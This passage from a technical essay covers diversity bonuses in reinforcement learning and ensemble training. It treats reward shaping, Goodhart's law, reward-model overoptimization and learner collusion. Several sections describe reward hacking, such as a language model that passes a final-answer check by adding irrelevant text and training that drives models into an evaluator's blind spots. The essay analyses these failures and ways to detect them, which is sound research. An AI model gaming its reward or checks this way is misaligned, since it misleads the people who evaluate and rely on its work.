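- Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potential that the agent gains on arriving at s₁ cancels when it leaves, and the same happens at s₂, so the total bonus is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the agent continues indefinitely and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so the bonus changes every policy's expected total by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

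The agent on the bicycle could still earn a positive bonus on some parts of a lap, but it could not raise its total by circling, which is enough for the theorem to hold. Ng and colleagues traced several known failures to bonuses that lacked this form. They also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between states can change the best policy in some environments. Such a bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer needs to know more about the task to be sure.

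Many tasks end after a limited number of steps, so the leftover term γⁿΦ(s_n) in the total bonus does not vanish. Here s_n is the state where the episode stops, which the agent can influence. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as the one that can change the best policy. The usual solution is to set the potential Φ of every final state to zero.

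### Bonuses that depend on history or on other answers

The theorem also requires a potential that depends only on the current state and stays fixed during training. Diversity bonuses often break both conditions. A novelty bonus falls as an agent revisits a state, so it depends on the agent's history. A score for how much an answer differs from the model's other answers depends on those other answers, so the same answer might score 0.9 early in training and 0.1 later, once the model writes it often.

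A potential can change during training without breaking the guarantee, but only under strict conditions. Bahrpeyma describes an extension of the theorem in which the bonus for arriving at a state and the bonus for leaving it use the same version of the potential, the one current on arrival, so the terms still cancel. This works for a potential that follows a schedule fixed in advance. If the potential depends on the current policy, any guarantee covers only a larger problem whose states include the learner itself. Bahrpeyma warns that the best policy in the original task may still change.

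Researchers have tried offsetting bonuses that depend on history so that they do not change which policy is best. In Bahrpeyma's version of *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the agent collects exploration bonuses throughout the episode, and the last step deducts their discounted total. This is guaranteed to work only if no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) drops that requirement and corrects the bonus at every step, using the agent's own estimates of future reward, so that the bonus does not make a worse action look better. According to Bahrpeyma, this kept the benefit of exploration bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, where earlier corrections did no better than training without bonuses. The guarantee for the 2025 method assumes that training settles on a stable policy.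 A cruder remedy, which the same paper attributes to earlier work, is to shrink the bonus to zero by the end of training.

### DIVER, a combination for language models

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies potential-based shaping to language models that solve maths problems. Its method, DIVER, has the model write eight answers to each problem and gives each answer a diversity score. One version of the score measures how few word sequences an answer shares with the others. Another measures the fraction of the answer's formulas that appear in none of the others.

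In DIVER, a state is the text written so far and an action adds one token, a word or part of a word. The potential is the diversity of the text. When Hu and colleagues add up the bonuses for a whole answer, everything cancels except

total bonus = γᵀ × diversity of the finished answer

where T is the number of tokens. They present this as convenient, since nobody has to score half-written answers, and offer a proof that the best policy stays the same.

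But this remaining term has to be zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which Hu and colleagues cite, states that the potential must be zero in all final states. If DIVER followed that rule, the total bonus would be zero for every answer. GRPO gives each answer a single reward for the whole text, so the bonus would contribute nothing to training.

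DIVER's bonus does change which policy is best. A model that always writes the same correct answer gets the highest possible reward for correctness but no diversity bonus, so under DIVER's reward it scores lower than a model that writes several different correct answers. A designer who wants varied solutions would presumably want this, but it conflicts with the guarantee that the bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. Although a bonus that met this guarantee could help a model explore, it could not make a varied model score higher than a repetitive one that is always correct.

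Hu and colleagues warn that a model may still over-exploit the bonus during training even if the theorem holds and the best policy is unchanged, because on hard problems it is much easier to produce a different answer than a correct one. Bahrpeyma makes the general point that these theorems concern the best policies and not the path that training takes. DIVER therefore caps the diversity score at 0.65, uses a weight of λ = 0.1 that falls during training, and gives the bonus only for correct answers. In practice it is a weighted sum in which the largest possible bonus is 0.065, compared with a reward of 1 for being correct.

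The gate was essential. When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the answers became extremely long and test scores fell sharply. Adding a length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy was still poor. If these runs used the same weight and cap, the bonus was too small to lift a wrong answer above a correct one, so that did not cause the failure. A plausible cause is the division by the standard deviation, which DIVER keeps. When all eight answers were wrong, only the tiny bonus separated their rewards, so the division would have turned it into a strong incentive to be different, and longer answers were an easy way to do that.

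With the gate in place, DIVER made modest gains. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, DIVER with the formula-based score averaged 43.0% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for closely matched training without the bonus and 41.8% for the best competing exploration method. The gap was slightly wider when the model had 32 attempts at each problem, with at least one correct attempt on 70.5% of problems on average, against 67.7% for the best competitor.

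### Fixing the amount of diversity

With a weighted sum, the designer sets a price for diversity and finds out after training how much of it the system bought. A constraint works the other way round. The designer chooses the amount, and training finds the best performance available at that level. (Some mixtures of experts are similar in spirit, in that they balance the use of their experts by adjusting the router, with no extra loss term.)

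Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built such a constraint into the policies themselves. Their method, DiCo, applies to a team of agents that learn together. The unit of diversity is the action each agent would take in response to the same observation, and the measure is the mean pairwise distance between the agents' actions, averaged over many observations. (For agents that choose actions at random, it is a distance between their probability distributions.)

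Each agent's action is the sum of a part that all agents share and a part of its own:

action = shared part + (target diversity / current diversity) × own part

The current diversity is measured on the agents' own parts before rescaling. Suppose the shared part is 0 and two agents' own parts are +1 and −1, so the distance between them is 2. If the target is 0.5, DiCo multiplies both parts by a quarter, and the actions become +0.25 and −0.25, which are 0.5 apart. During training, DiCo uses a running estimate of the current diversity, so the resulting diversity is close to the target but not exactly equal to it.

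Training then maximises the task reward alone. Since only the average diversity is fixed, the agents can learn where to be different. In one test, two agents had to reach separate goals. With a low diversity target, both settled near the midpoint between the goals. With a higher target, they acted differently when they were between the goals and had to travel in opposite directions, and similarly when both goals were in the same direction.

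The constraint can also help a team find a better strategy. In a game of tag, two chasers trained without a constraint reached a diversity of 0.3 and just ran after the target. When Bettini and colleagues set the level to 0.6, the chasers learned to trap the target and cut off its escape, and their reward almost doubled. But in a task where both agents had to reach the same goal, reward fell as the required diversity rose, and at a level of 1 only one agent could reach the goal.

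DiCo replaces the problem of choosing λ with that of choosing a target. A target that is too high can prevent learning. In the task with separate goals, training became unstable at a target of 1.5 because the agents could not act alike even where they needed to. One alternative is to set only a minimum or a maximum and rescale the policies only when their diversity crosses that limit. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) uses such constraints in its exploration experiments.

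Agents can also satisfy a diversity constraint without behaving differently. If the strongest possible push is 1 and two agents output 1 and 5, the environment reduces the 5 to 1. Both agents then do the same thing, but their measured distance is 4. Bettini and colleagues discourage this by penalizing actions outside the limits. DiCo is designed to leave the training objective unchanged, but in such cases it needs this penalty as an auxiliary objective. It also requires continuous actions, such as forces, so it does not carry over directly to a language model, which chooses among discrete tokens.

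ADiCo, a recent successor to DiCo, searches for the target diversity during training. In a navigation task in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it reached a diversity of about 1.2 to 1.3 whether it started from a target of 0, 0.5 or 1.0. DiCo did worse with its target fixed at 0 or 0.5, and its agents took longer to finish even with the best fixed target, 1.0. This result is encouraging for teams whose only aim is to do the task well. A designer who wants diversity for another reason, such as resilience when an agent fails, would have to tune the target against a measure of that goal instead. Bettini and colleagues outline a way to do this by retraining the team at one level of diversity after another until the measure is close to its desired value.

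## Why a measure of diversity can fail once it is a target

Agents that raise their diversity score with pushes stronger than the environment allows are an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. His original version concerned monetary policy and held that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, apply the idea to any goal and any proxy for it. They distinguish four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the link between the two. An invented example about diversity goes with each:

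- Regressional failure comes from noise in the proxy. A team generates 1,000 sets of answers and keeps the set with the largest average distance between embeddings. The embeddings are imprecise, so the winning set is probably less varied than its score suggests.
- Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the proxy to values at which the old relationship no longer holds. Ordinary answers that share few phrases usually differ in content too, but answers that share no phrases at all may be mostly gibberish.
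- Causal failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. Classifiers trained on different data disagree more often and share fewer mistakes, because the difference in data causes both. Adding random noise to their predictions makes them disagree even more, but they still misread the same images.
- Adversarial failure involves another party with aims of its own. A company pays suppliers for models unlike the ones it already has. One supplier copies an existing model and alters its answers to the questions the company uses for comparison.

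The mechanisms often occur together. Gradient descent has no aims of its own, so the first three are enough to explain most failures of a diversity term in training.

### Choosing the item with the highest score

Suppose a diversity score is the sum of useful variety and irrelevant variety. The two parts are independent, with a mean of zero, so an average item scores 0. If both are normally distributed, then

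expected useful variety = score × V_u / (V_u + V_i)

where V_u is the variance of useful variety and V_i that of irrelevant variety. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so an item that scores 4 has an expected useful variety of only 2. If irrelevant variety had three times the variance of useful variety, the answer would be 1.

The score overstates how much useful variety the designer gets, but expected useful variety still rises with the score, so the item with the highest score remains the best choice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the general formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and conclude that noise of this kind cannot by itself make true quality fall.

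That conclusion depends on the shapes of the distributions. Suppose useful variety is always either +1 or −1, with equal chances, and irrelevant variety is still normal with a variance of 1. The variances are still equal, but the expected useful variety is now about 1 whether an item scores 4 or 40. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes mathematical results that fit this pattern. Optimisation stays useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the proxy's error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful. Optimising for a measure of diversity could easily have this problem, since a maths problem may have only three different solutions, but each can be worded in any number of ways.

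Picking the highest score also fails if the score is noisier for some items than for others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five are worth −$20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. The highest estimate will usually belong to one of the −$20 options. A diversity score that is less reliable on garbled text than on fluent text would favour garbled text in the same way.

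### Producing a high score

Training changes a system so that it produces higher-scoring items, rather than only choosing among existing ones, so it matters how much effort each kind of variety takes. Suppose a system has 10 units of effort, each unit of useful variety takes 2, each unit of irrelevant variety takes 1, and the score counts both kinds equally. The system then gets its highest score by producing only irrelevant variety.

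| Budget spent on useful variety | Useful units | Irrelevant units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Each unit of useful variety uses as much of the budget as two irrelevant units, so including it lowers the score by 1. Training that maximises the score therefore produces only irrelevant variety. In the selection example, half of a high score came from useful variety, but here none of it does. In a real system, producing variety might use up training steps or network capacity, or reduce task reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for reward hacking in general: training pushes models into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores are easier to get there.

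The outcome depends on how much training each kind of variety requires. If each unit of irrelevant variety required 3 units of training, the same total amount of training would produce five units of useful variety and no irrelevant variety. A designer can therefore fix the problem either by measuring diversity better or by making irrelevant variety harder to produce.

In practice, each extra unit of something usually takes more resources than the last. Neth discusses an example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, using a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Two things, x and y (here, perhaps diversity and accuracy), are equally valuable, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. The proxy includes only x, so maximising it leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers total value from 6 to 4.25 if the system started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it started with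 2 of each.

A system that starts with x and y both at 2 has resources to spare, so training could raise x to 4 without reducing y. That would bring the total to 6, not far below the best possible 6.64. Beyond that point, x can grow only at the expense of y, and the total drops towards 4.25. So x stops being a good proxy for the total once the spare resources run out, although the proxy itself has not changed.

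### Hackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy could never mislead. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair of proxy and true scale is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, there is no such reversal as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But if the robot can also act at random, the two scales can rank policies in opposite orders. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true scale.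 A diversity score that counts only two of three equally useful strategies would have the same defect.

The main theorem generalises this. If policies may be random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two gives every policy the same value. This holds even among only the policies that already do well on the proxy. With a finite list of policies, a proxy can leave out some of the true reward's distinctions and still be unhackable.

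Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, because training may never reach the pair of policies on which the proxy and the goal disagree. The theorem also covers only rewards that add up over the situations an agent visits, so it doesn't apply directly to entropy or the determinant, which depend on a whole distribution or set. For scores like these, an unhackable proxy can be simpler than the goal. For example, capping a perfect diversity score at some value would erase some distinctions without reversing any, though the designer would need a perfect score to begin with.

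*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict standard. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the system before training. In the exact definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes, reward hacking has occurred if the policy that is best according to the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, Neth's example is a failure when the system starts with 3 of each good, but not when it starts with 2. This standard seems more useful for diversity training because it tests whether the added term made the system worse.

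### What is special about diversity

So far, diversity could have been any proxy. One thing that sets it apart is that it belongs to a set and not to any single member. Suppose a model gives two good answers to a question, one formal and one chatty. Training can move them apart by making the formal answer stiffer and the chatty one sillier, so the distance grows while both get worse. The average accuracy of several classifiers, by contrast, can only rise if at least one of them improves. (Ensemble members can even inflate their own errors in directions that cancel out in the average, a problem called learner collusion.)

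This weakness matters less when each member must also meet a standard individually. It disappears when the score compares the members with something fixed instead of with each other. For example, if a puzzle has six known solutions and the score counts how many of them the answers cover, the score can rise only when an answer reaches one of the six that was not already covered.

Noise is also often the easiest source of diversity, because random items differ without any coordination, while finding several different good answers takes far more work. Four random vectors of length 1 in 384 dimensions, the size of the sentence embeddings that Su and colleagues used, typically have cosines of about 0.05 with one another. The determinant of their cosine matrix averages 0.98, almost the maximum of 1.

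Whether noise is an easy way to raise a diversity score depends on the measure and on the rest of the objective. Gibberish doesn't produce random vectors, and an embedding model might place all of it close together. Some kinds of diversity also require skill. An agent that moves at random through a large maze will mostly stay near the start, so a score for reaching different distant rooms rewards agents that can find their way. Designers can also make noise harder to exploit by adding a quality check, as *GARDO* (2025) does for image generators. But a check stops only the noise it can detect. Chen and colleagues saw a model get past a check on its final answers by adding irrelevant text after a correct answer.

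The best diversity score depends on the task, unlike accuracy, which is best at 100%. Four unrelated answers are a poor response to a question about the boiling point of water, but a request for café names calls for much more variety. In Bettini and colleagues' experiments, more diversity helped in the game of tag but hurt when both agents had to reach the same goal. Adding diversity to the reward doesn't determine the right amount either. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a bonus with too small a weight may fail to induce diversity, while too large a weight makes policies with low reward optimal.

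This also has exceptions. When every additional item has value, as with valid test cases for a program, more is better until they cost too much to produce. If a designer wants a model's answers to match the spread of opinion in a survey, the survey determines the right amount of diversity. The score should then measure how closely the answers match the survey, so that the highest score is the result the designer wants.

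### The case for optimising an imperfect proxy

All training uses proxies, so being imperfect is not enough reason to reject diversity scores. Even the task loss is measured on a finite set of examples, while the designer wants good performance on new ones. A network that memorises its training examples has an excellent task loss but may do badly on new ones. This is overfitting, which Gao and colleagues note can be seen as a special case of Goodhart's law. Machine learning still works, partly because developers stop training before the proxy becomes too misleading.

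Even a little optimisation can improve a model's answers considerably. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. OpenAI reports that picking the best of only four answers significantly improved results with human judges. Reinforcement learning can optimise much further. The KL divergence, a common measure of how far it has gone, compares the trained model's output probabilities with the original ones. In tasks such as summarising text, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence) before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per question to reach the same divergence.

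Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in detail in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the gold score. For best-of-n the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Having fitted the formula to results with up to 1,000 answers, they used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and the predictions held. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal failure, as training produces answers unlike any that the reward model has learned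 to judge. A penalty on the KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Later work found a similar curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a reward model can bear. If people or a gold model made M comparisons to train it, and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

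√(the smaller of ln M and K)

So K should grow only with the logarithm of M, and going beyond that risks a decline. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, growth closely matched the prediction. More data cannot improve a diversity score with a fixed formula, such as mean pairwise distance, in this way, although it might improve the embedding used to compute it.

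An early gain is not guaranteed, however. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions was 50% after 15 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the proxy reward rose. That test was small, but accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points by the end of training. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, draws on earlier work to list four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Some proxy errors do no harm, such as overstating every item by the same amount, which leaves the ranking correct.

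These experiments all used quality scores, so they support the case for mild diversity training only by analogy. The city recommendations and the game of tag are more direct evidence that a diversity objective can help. Hu and colleagues' runs without a correctness gate are evidence that it can also go badly wrong. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. For a diversity term in an ordinary training run, it may be enough to notice the breaking point when it arrives, provided the designer has some way to detect it.

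### How to detect the failure

The metrics that developers usually watch won't show a drop in quality. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward can keep rising and the KL divergence can stay within its limit while quality falls, so nothing looks wrong until someone runs a separate evaluation.

The simplest remedy is a measure that training does not optimise. A designer who trains on embedding distance could ask people to sort samples of the answers by meaning. If the distance grows but the number of groups doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the embedding. Checking with another embedding model is cheaper but less reliable, since two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The checks also need to start early and continue throughout training. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy dropped by a third between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

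Another approach is to remove whatever might be inflating the score and measure again. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) did this with a model whose reward for its reasoning steps had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training on that reward. When the researchers rephrased the model's reasoning without changing its content, the reward fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain had come from style. For diversity, a designer could rewrite all the answers in one plain style, cut everything after the final answer, or drop one member of an ensemble, and then recompute the score. A large drop shows that the removed feature accounted for much of the measured diversity. A stable score rules out only the suspected cause, and the remaining diversity may still be useless.

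Removing a known exploit from the training objective may not solve the problem either. In the 2024 study of direct alignment methods, correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

The most important check is whether the system improves at what diversity was meant to achieve. If the purpose is to reduce shared errors, the combined prediction should be more accurate. If it is to find new solutions, more problems should have at least one correct answer among several attempts. If it is caution, disagreement should be high on ambiguous inputs and low on ordinary ones. Wahi gives an example from outside diversity training in which only this kind of check exposed the failure. A change to a prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary associated with passing scores, but the system was no more precise at identifying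 defects.

A system trained for diversity should be compared with one of the same size and training time but without the diversity term, since separately trained networks already differ somewhat. The comparison should also include more than an overall average. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained on a visual reward model and found cases in which task success rose while one kind of failure became more common. An ensemble could similarly become more accurate overall but less accurate on the rare inputs for which the designer wanted diversity.

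Every check loses some of its independence once the designer acts on it. A designer who uses a test to choose the weight λ or decide when to stop training is mildly optimising against that test, and so should keep at least one test of whether the diversity serves its purpose unused until the end.

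## Disagreement between the models in an ensemble

With most systems, only an experiment can show whether a diversity score serves its purpose. Ensembles that predict a number seem to be an exception, because an exact formula relates the ensemble's error to the disagreement among its members. Researchers have treated disagreement as a training goal since the 1990s, but the results have often been poor, and the same formula helps explain why.

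### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose the true value is y, member j of the ensemble predicts f_j, and the ensemble predicts the members' average, f̄. A member's error is its deviation from the average plus the average's own error:

f_j − y = (f_j − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(f_j − y)² = (f_j − f̄)² + 2(f_j − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)²

Now take the average over all members. The middle term vanishes, because the members' deviations from their own average always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

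(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_j − y)² − average of (f_j − f̄)²

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their predictions around that average prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called this spread the ambiguity, and the formula is now called the ambiguity decomposition. Because the spread is never negative, the ensemble's squared error is never higher than the average of its members' errors, though its best member may have a lower error. A designer can measure the spread without knowing the right answers, since it depends only on the predictions.

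The formula makes disagreement look like a goal. If the average error of the members stays the same, every unit of extra spread takes a unit off the ensemble's error. But changing a member's prediction usually changes both terms. In this example the true value is 10:

| Predictions | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 11, 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 5, 11, 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
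| 8, 11, 17 | 18 | 14 | 4 |

Moving the 8 down to 5 raises the spread from 6 to 14, and so does moving the 14 up to 17, so the spread alone doesn't show which change helps. Lowering the 8 helps because it balances the two predictions that are too high, while raising the 14 hurts because the ensemble was already too high.

In 1999 Liu and Yao proposed negative correlation learning, which trains the members together and penalises each one for deviating from the average in the same direction as the others. The penalty for member j is

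penalty = (f_j − f̄) × (sum of the other members' deviations from f̄)

The deviations from the ensemble mean add up to zero, so the other members' deviations add up to minus the member's own. The penalty is therefore −(f_j − f̄)², and lowering it means raising the spread. The method thus rewards the same quantity that appears in the ambiguity decomposition, although it appears to target correlated errors.

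*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to classifiers. It defines diversity as the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble, and shows that for any smooth loss this is a weighted version of the spread. A classifier's usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. If one member gives the correct label 90% and another gives it 50%, their losses average 0.40. The ensemble gives it 70%, the average of the two, so its loss is 0.36 and the diversity is 0.04.

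### Rewarding disagreement too strongly

A designer who wants more disagreement can put a weight β on it:

objective = average member error − β × diversity

Since diversity is the average member error minus the ensemble error, this is the same as

objective = (1 − β) × average member error + β × ensemble error

With β = 0, each member trains independently. With β = 1, called joint training, the members train to minimize only the error of the ensemble as a whole. With β above 1, training rewards disagreement by more than the disagreement contributes to the ensemble's accuracy.

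Suppose the true value is 10 and two members both predict it correctly. If one prediction moves up by 3 and the other down by 3, the average squared error is 9 and the diversity is also 9. The ensemble still predicts 10, so its error is still 0. With β = 1.2, the objective falls from 0 to 9 − 1.2 × 9 = −1.8, and shifts of 30 would lower it to −180.

| Shifts | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
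| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +3 and −3 | 1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| +30 and −30 | 180 | 0 | −180 |

At β = 1.2, larger shifts keep lowering the objective without limit. Jeffares and colleagues prove that this happens for every β above 1 if a single member's loss can grow without limit. In an ensemble of two classifiers, for example, one member can be certain of the correct label while the other gives it a probability closer and closer to zero. The second member's loss then grows without limit, but the ensemble still gives the correct label a probability of at least 50%, so its loss never exceeds 0.69.

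Earlier work on regression had set the limit for β at M/(M − 1), where M is the number of members, which would allow any β below 2 for two members. But this limit only prevents a member from lowering the objective indefinitely by moving alone. If one of the two members shifts by 3 at β = 1.2, the objective rises to 1.8. It falls only when the two members move in opposite directions.

Setting β above 1 misstates the training objective, which can then keep falling while the ensemble gets no better. More data or better optimisation would therefore not help.

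### Training on the ensemble's own error

With β = 1, training targets the ensemble's error, which is what the designer wants to lower. Yet joint training usually gives worse ensembles than training each member separately. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) reports this result in all four image-recognition set-ups tested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, four independently trained networks together reached 80.7% accuracy. Joint training reached 79.3% when it averaged the networks' raw scores and 77.1% when it averaged their probabilities.

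Jeffares and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Five ResNet-18 networks (a standard 18-layer design) reached 68.10% accuracy when trained independently and 62.74% when trained jointly. Joint training was less accurate with all eight kinds of network they tested, by 4 to 14 percentage points.

They attribute this to learner collusion, in which members bias their predictions in opposite directions and the biases cancel in the average. Despite the name, the networks don't plan this. As the β = 1 column of the table shows, shifts that cancel add nothing to the loss, so training has no pressure to remove them. The biases cancel well on the training examples but may not on new inputs, and the members have gained no new ways of solving the task.

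To test this account, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks to predict numbers from four tabular datasets. As β approached 1, the spread on test data rose sharply, often far beyond the ensemble's squared error. They corrected each member by subtracting its average deviation from the ensemble's prediction over all inputs. This correction leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, and in the example with shifts of 3 it would remove all the diversity. At β = 1 it typically removed about half. The remaining half may not be useful either, because the correction would not remove biases that vary from input to input.

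They also dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random after training. This did little harm to most ensembles, but the error rose sharply near β = 1. Collusion would cause this, because a member's bias raises the ensemble's error once the member that balanced it is gone. In the two-member example, dropping either member raises the error from 0 to 9.

The spread grows so suddenly near β = 1 because of how the objective treats the ensemble's remaining error. For squared error, training with weight β is equivalent to training each member towards a target that overcorrects for that error by a factor α, where

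β = 1 − 1/(1 + α)²

Suppose the true value is 10 and the ensemble predicts 9. At β = 0.75, α is 1, so the members train towards 11. At β = 0.99, α is 9, so they train towards 19.

The evidence that collusion occurs is strong, but the evidence that it causes the whole loss of accuracy is weaker. On one of the four tabular datasets, the spread grew enormously but the test error hardly changed. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a single feature carried nearly all the useful information, so real diversity could not have helped. The direct tests for collusion used small regression networks, while the accuracy losses on ImageNet came from large classifiers. In image classification, they found a wider gap between training and test loss under joint training, which fits their account. But the jointly trained networks also learned more slowly, so some of the lost accuracy may come from a harder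 optimisation problem.

An obvious fix is to leave out some members at random in each training step, so that training cannot rely on one member to cancel another's bias. Jeffares and colleagues tried this, and the inflated diversity fell. But the ensemble did not improve, because each member trained on fewer examples and became weaker. Setting β between 0 and 1 was more promising, and gave the lowest test loss with small image networks.

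In *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) argue that their results cast doubt on such explanations of why joint training fails. They trained a network to recognise speech sounds, words or imagined digits from groups of brain recordings. Averaging the network's raw scores over each group during training beat every alternative in 6 of 7 settings. With 100 recordings of each speech sound, this method reached 64% accuracy, against 11% for a network that trained on single recordings and averaged its predictions afterwards.

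However, one network processed every recording, and the recordings had no fixed places in the group. This ruled out the simplest kind of collusion, because no recording could acquire a permanent bias of +3 to balance another's −3. The result counts more strongly against Lee and colleagues' suspicion that joint training fails because averaging raw scores sends the same gradient to every member. The recordings in a group also receive the same gradient on their scores, yet training works well. Jeffares and colleagues had already pointed out that averaging probabilities gives the members different gradients, yet joint training still fails.

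### Why larger networks gain less

Joint training is an extreme case. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a milder reward for disagreement would work, using 574 ensembles, four diversity terms, four image datasets and six kinds of network. They rewarded and penalised disagreement at various strengths and compared the resulting accuracy with that of ordinary ensembles.

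| Networks and training | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, disagreement rewarded | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Large, disagreement rewarded | 10% | 29% | 61% |
| Small, disagreement penalised | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Large, disagreement penalised | 24% | 50% | 26% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 73% instead of 78% for the small networks that improved.) Rewarding disagreement usually helped small networks and usually hurt large ones. Penalising it mostly hurt small networks but made little difference to large ones. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18s scored 71.5%. The score fell to 71.1% at the equivalent of β = 0.5 and to 70.2% at β = 0.9.

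Abe and colleagues explain the difference by how often a network is both confident and correct. Suppose four members each give the correct label a probability of 99%. They can disagree more only if at least one of them becomes less sure. If one drops to 59%, the ensemble's probability falls to 89% and its loss rises from 0.01 to 0.12. The other members can't make up for this because each can rise by only one percentage point. Large networks make many confident, correct predictions. A ResNet-50, a deeper relative of the ResNet-18, gave more than 90% confidence to about 55% of the ImageNet validation images, and about 95% of those predictions were correct. Small networks are more often wrong or unsure, so disagreement has more room to help.

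Ideally, a diversity term would affect only the mistakes. Abe and colleagues found the test images on which the term had produced the most disagreement, and an ordinary ensemble classified most of them correctly. Affecting correct predictions is hard to avoid, since spreading out only the wrong ones would require knowing in advance which they were.

The explanation also predicts that rewarding disagreement should be safer in regression, where an overestimate can cancel an underestimate. In 12 of 16 cases, large networks trained with squared error did improve when the training rewarded disagreement. This is compatible with the collusion that Jeffares and colleagues found in regression, because they also found that an inflated spread doesn't always raise the test error. A second check was less clear, because training the networks to be less confident reduced the harm from the diversity term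 without removing it.

Some sources of diversity, such as combining networks with different architectures, don't weaken the members. Abe and colleagues formed over 1,000 ensembles from 304 independently trained networks. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with a single architecture. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which disagreed very little. Choosing stronger members would therefore usually have improved an ensemble more than choosing diverse ones. Among random forests, which combine many decision trees, the most diverse forest was instead the best.

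### Disagreement in newer and larger models

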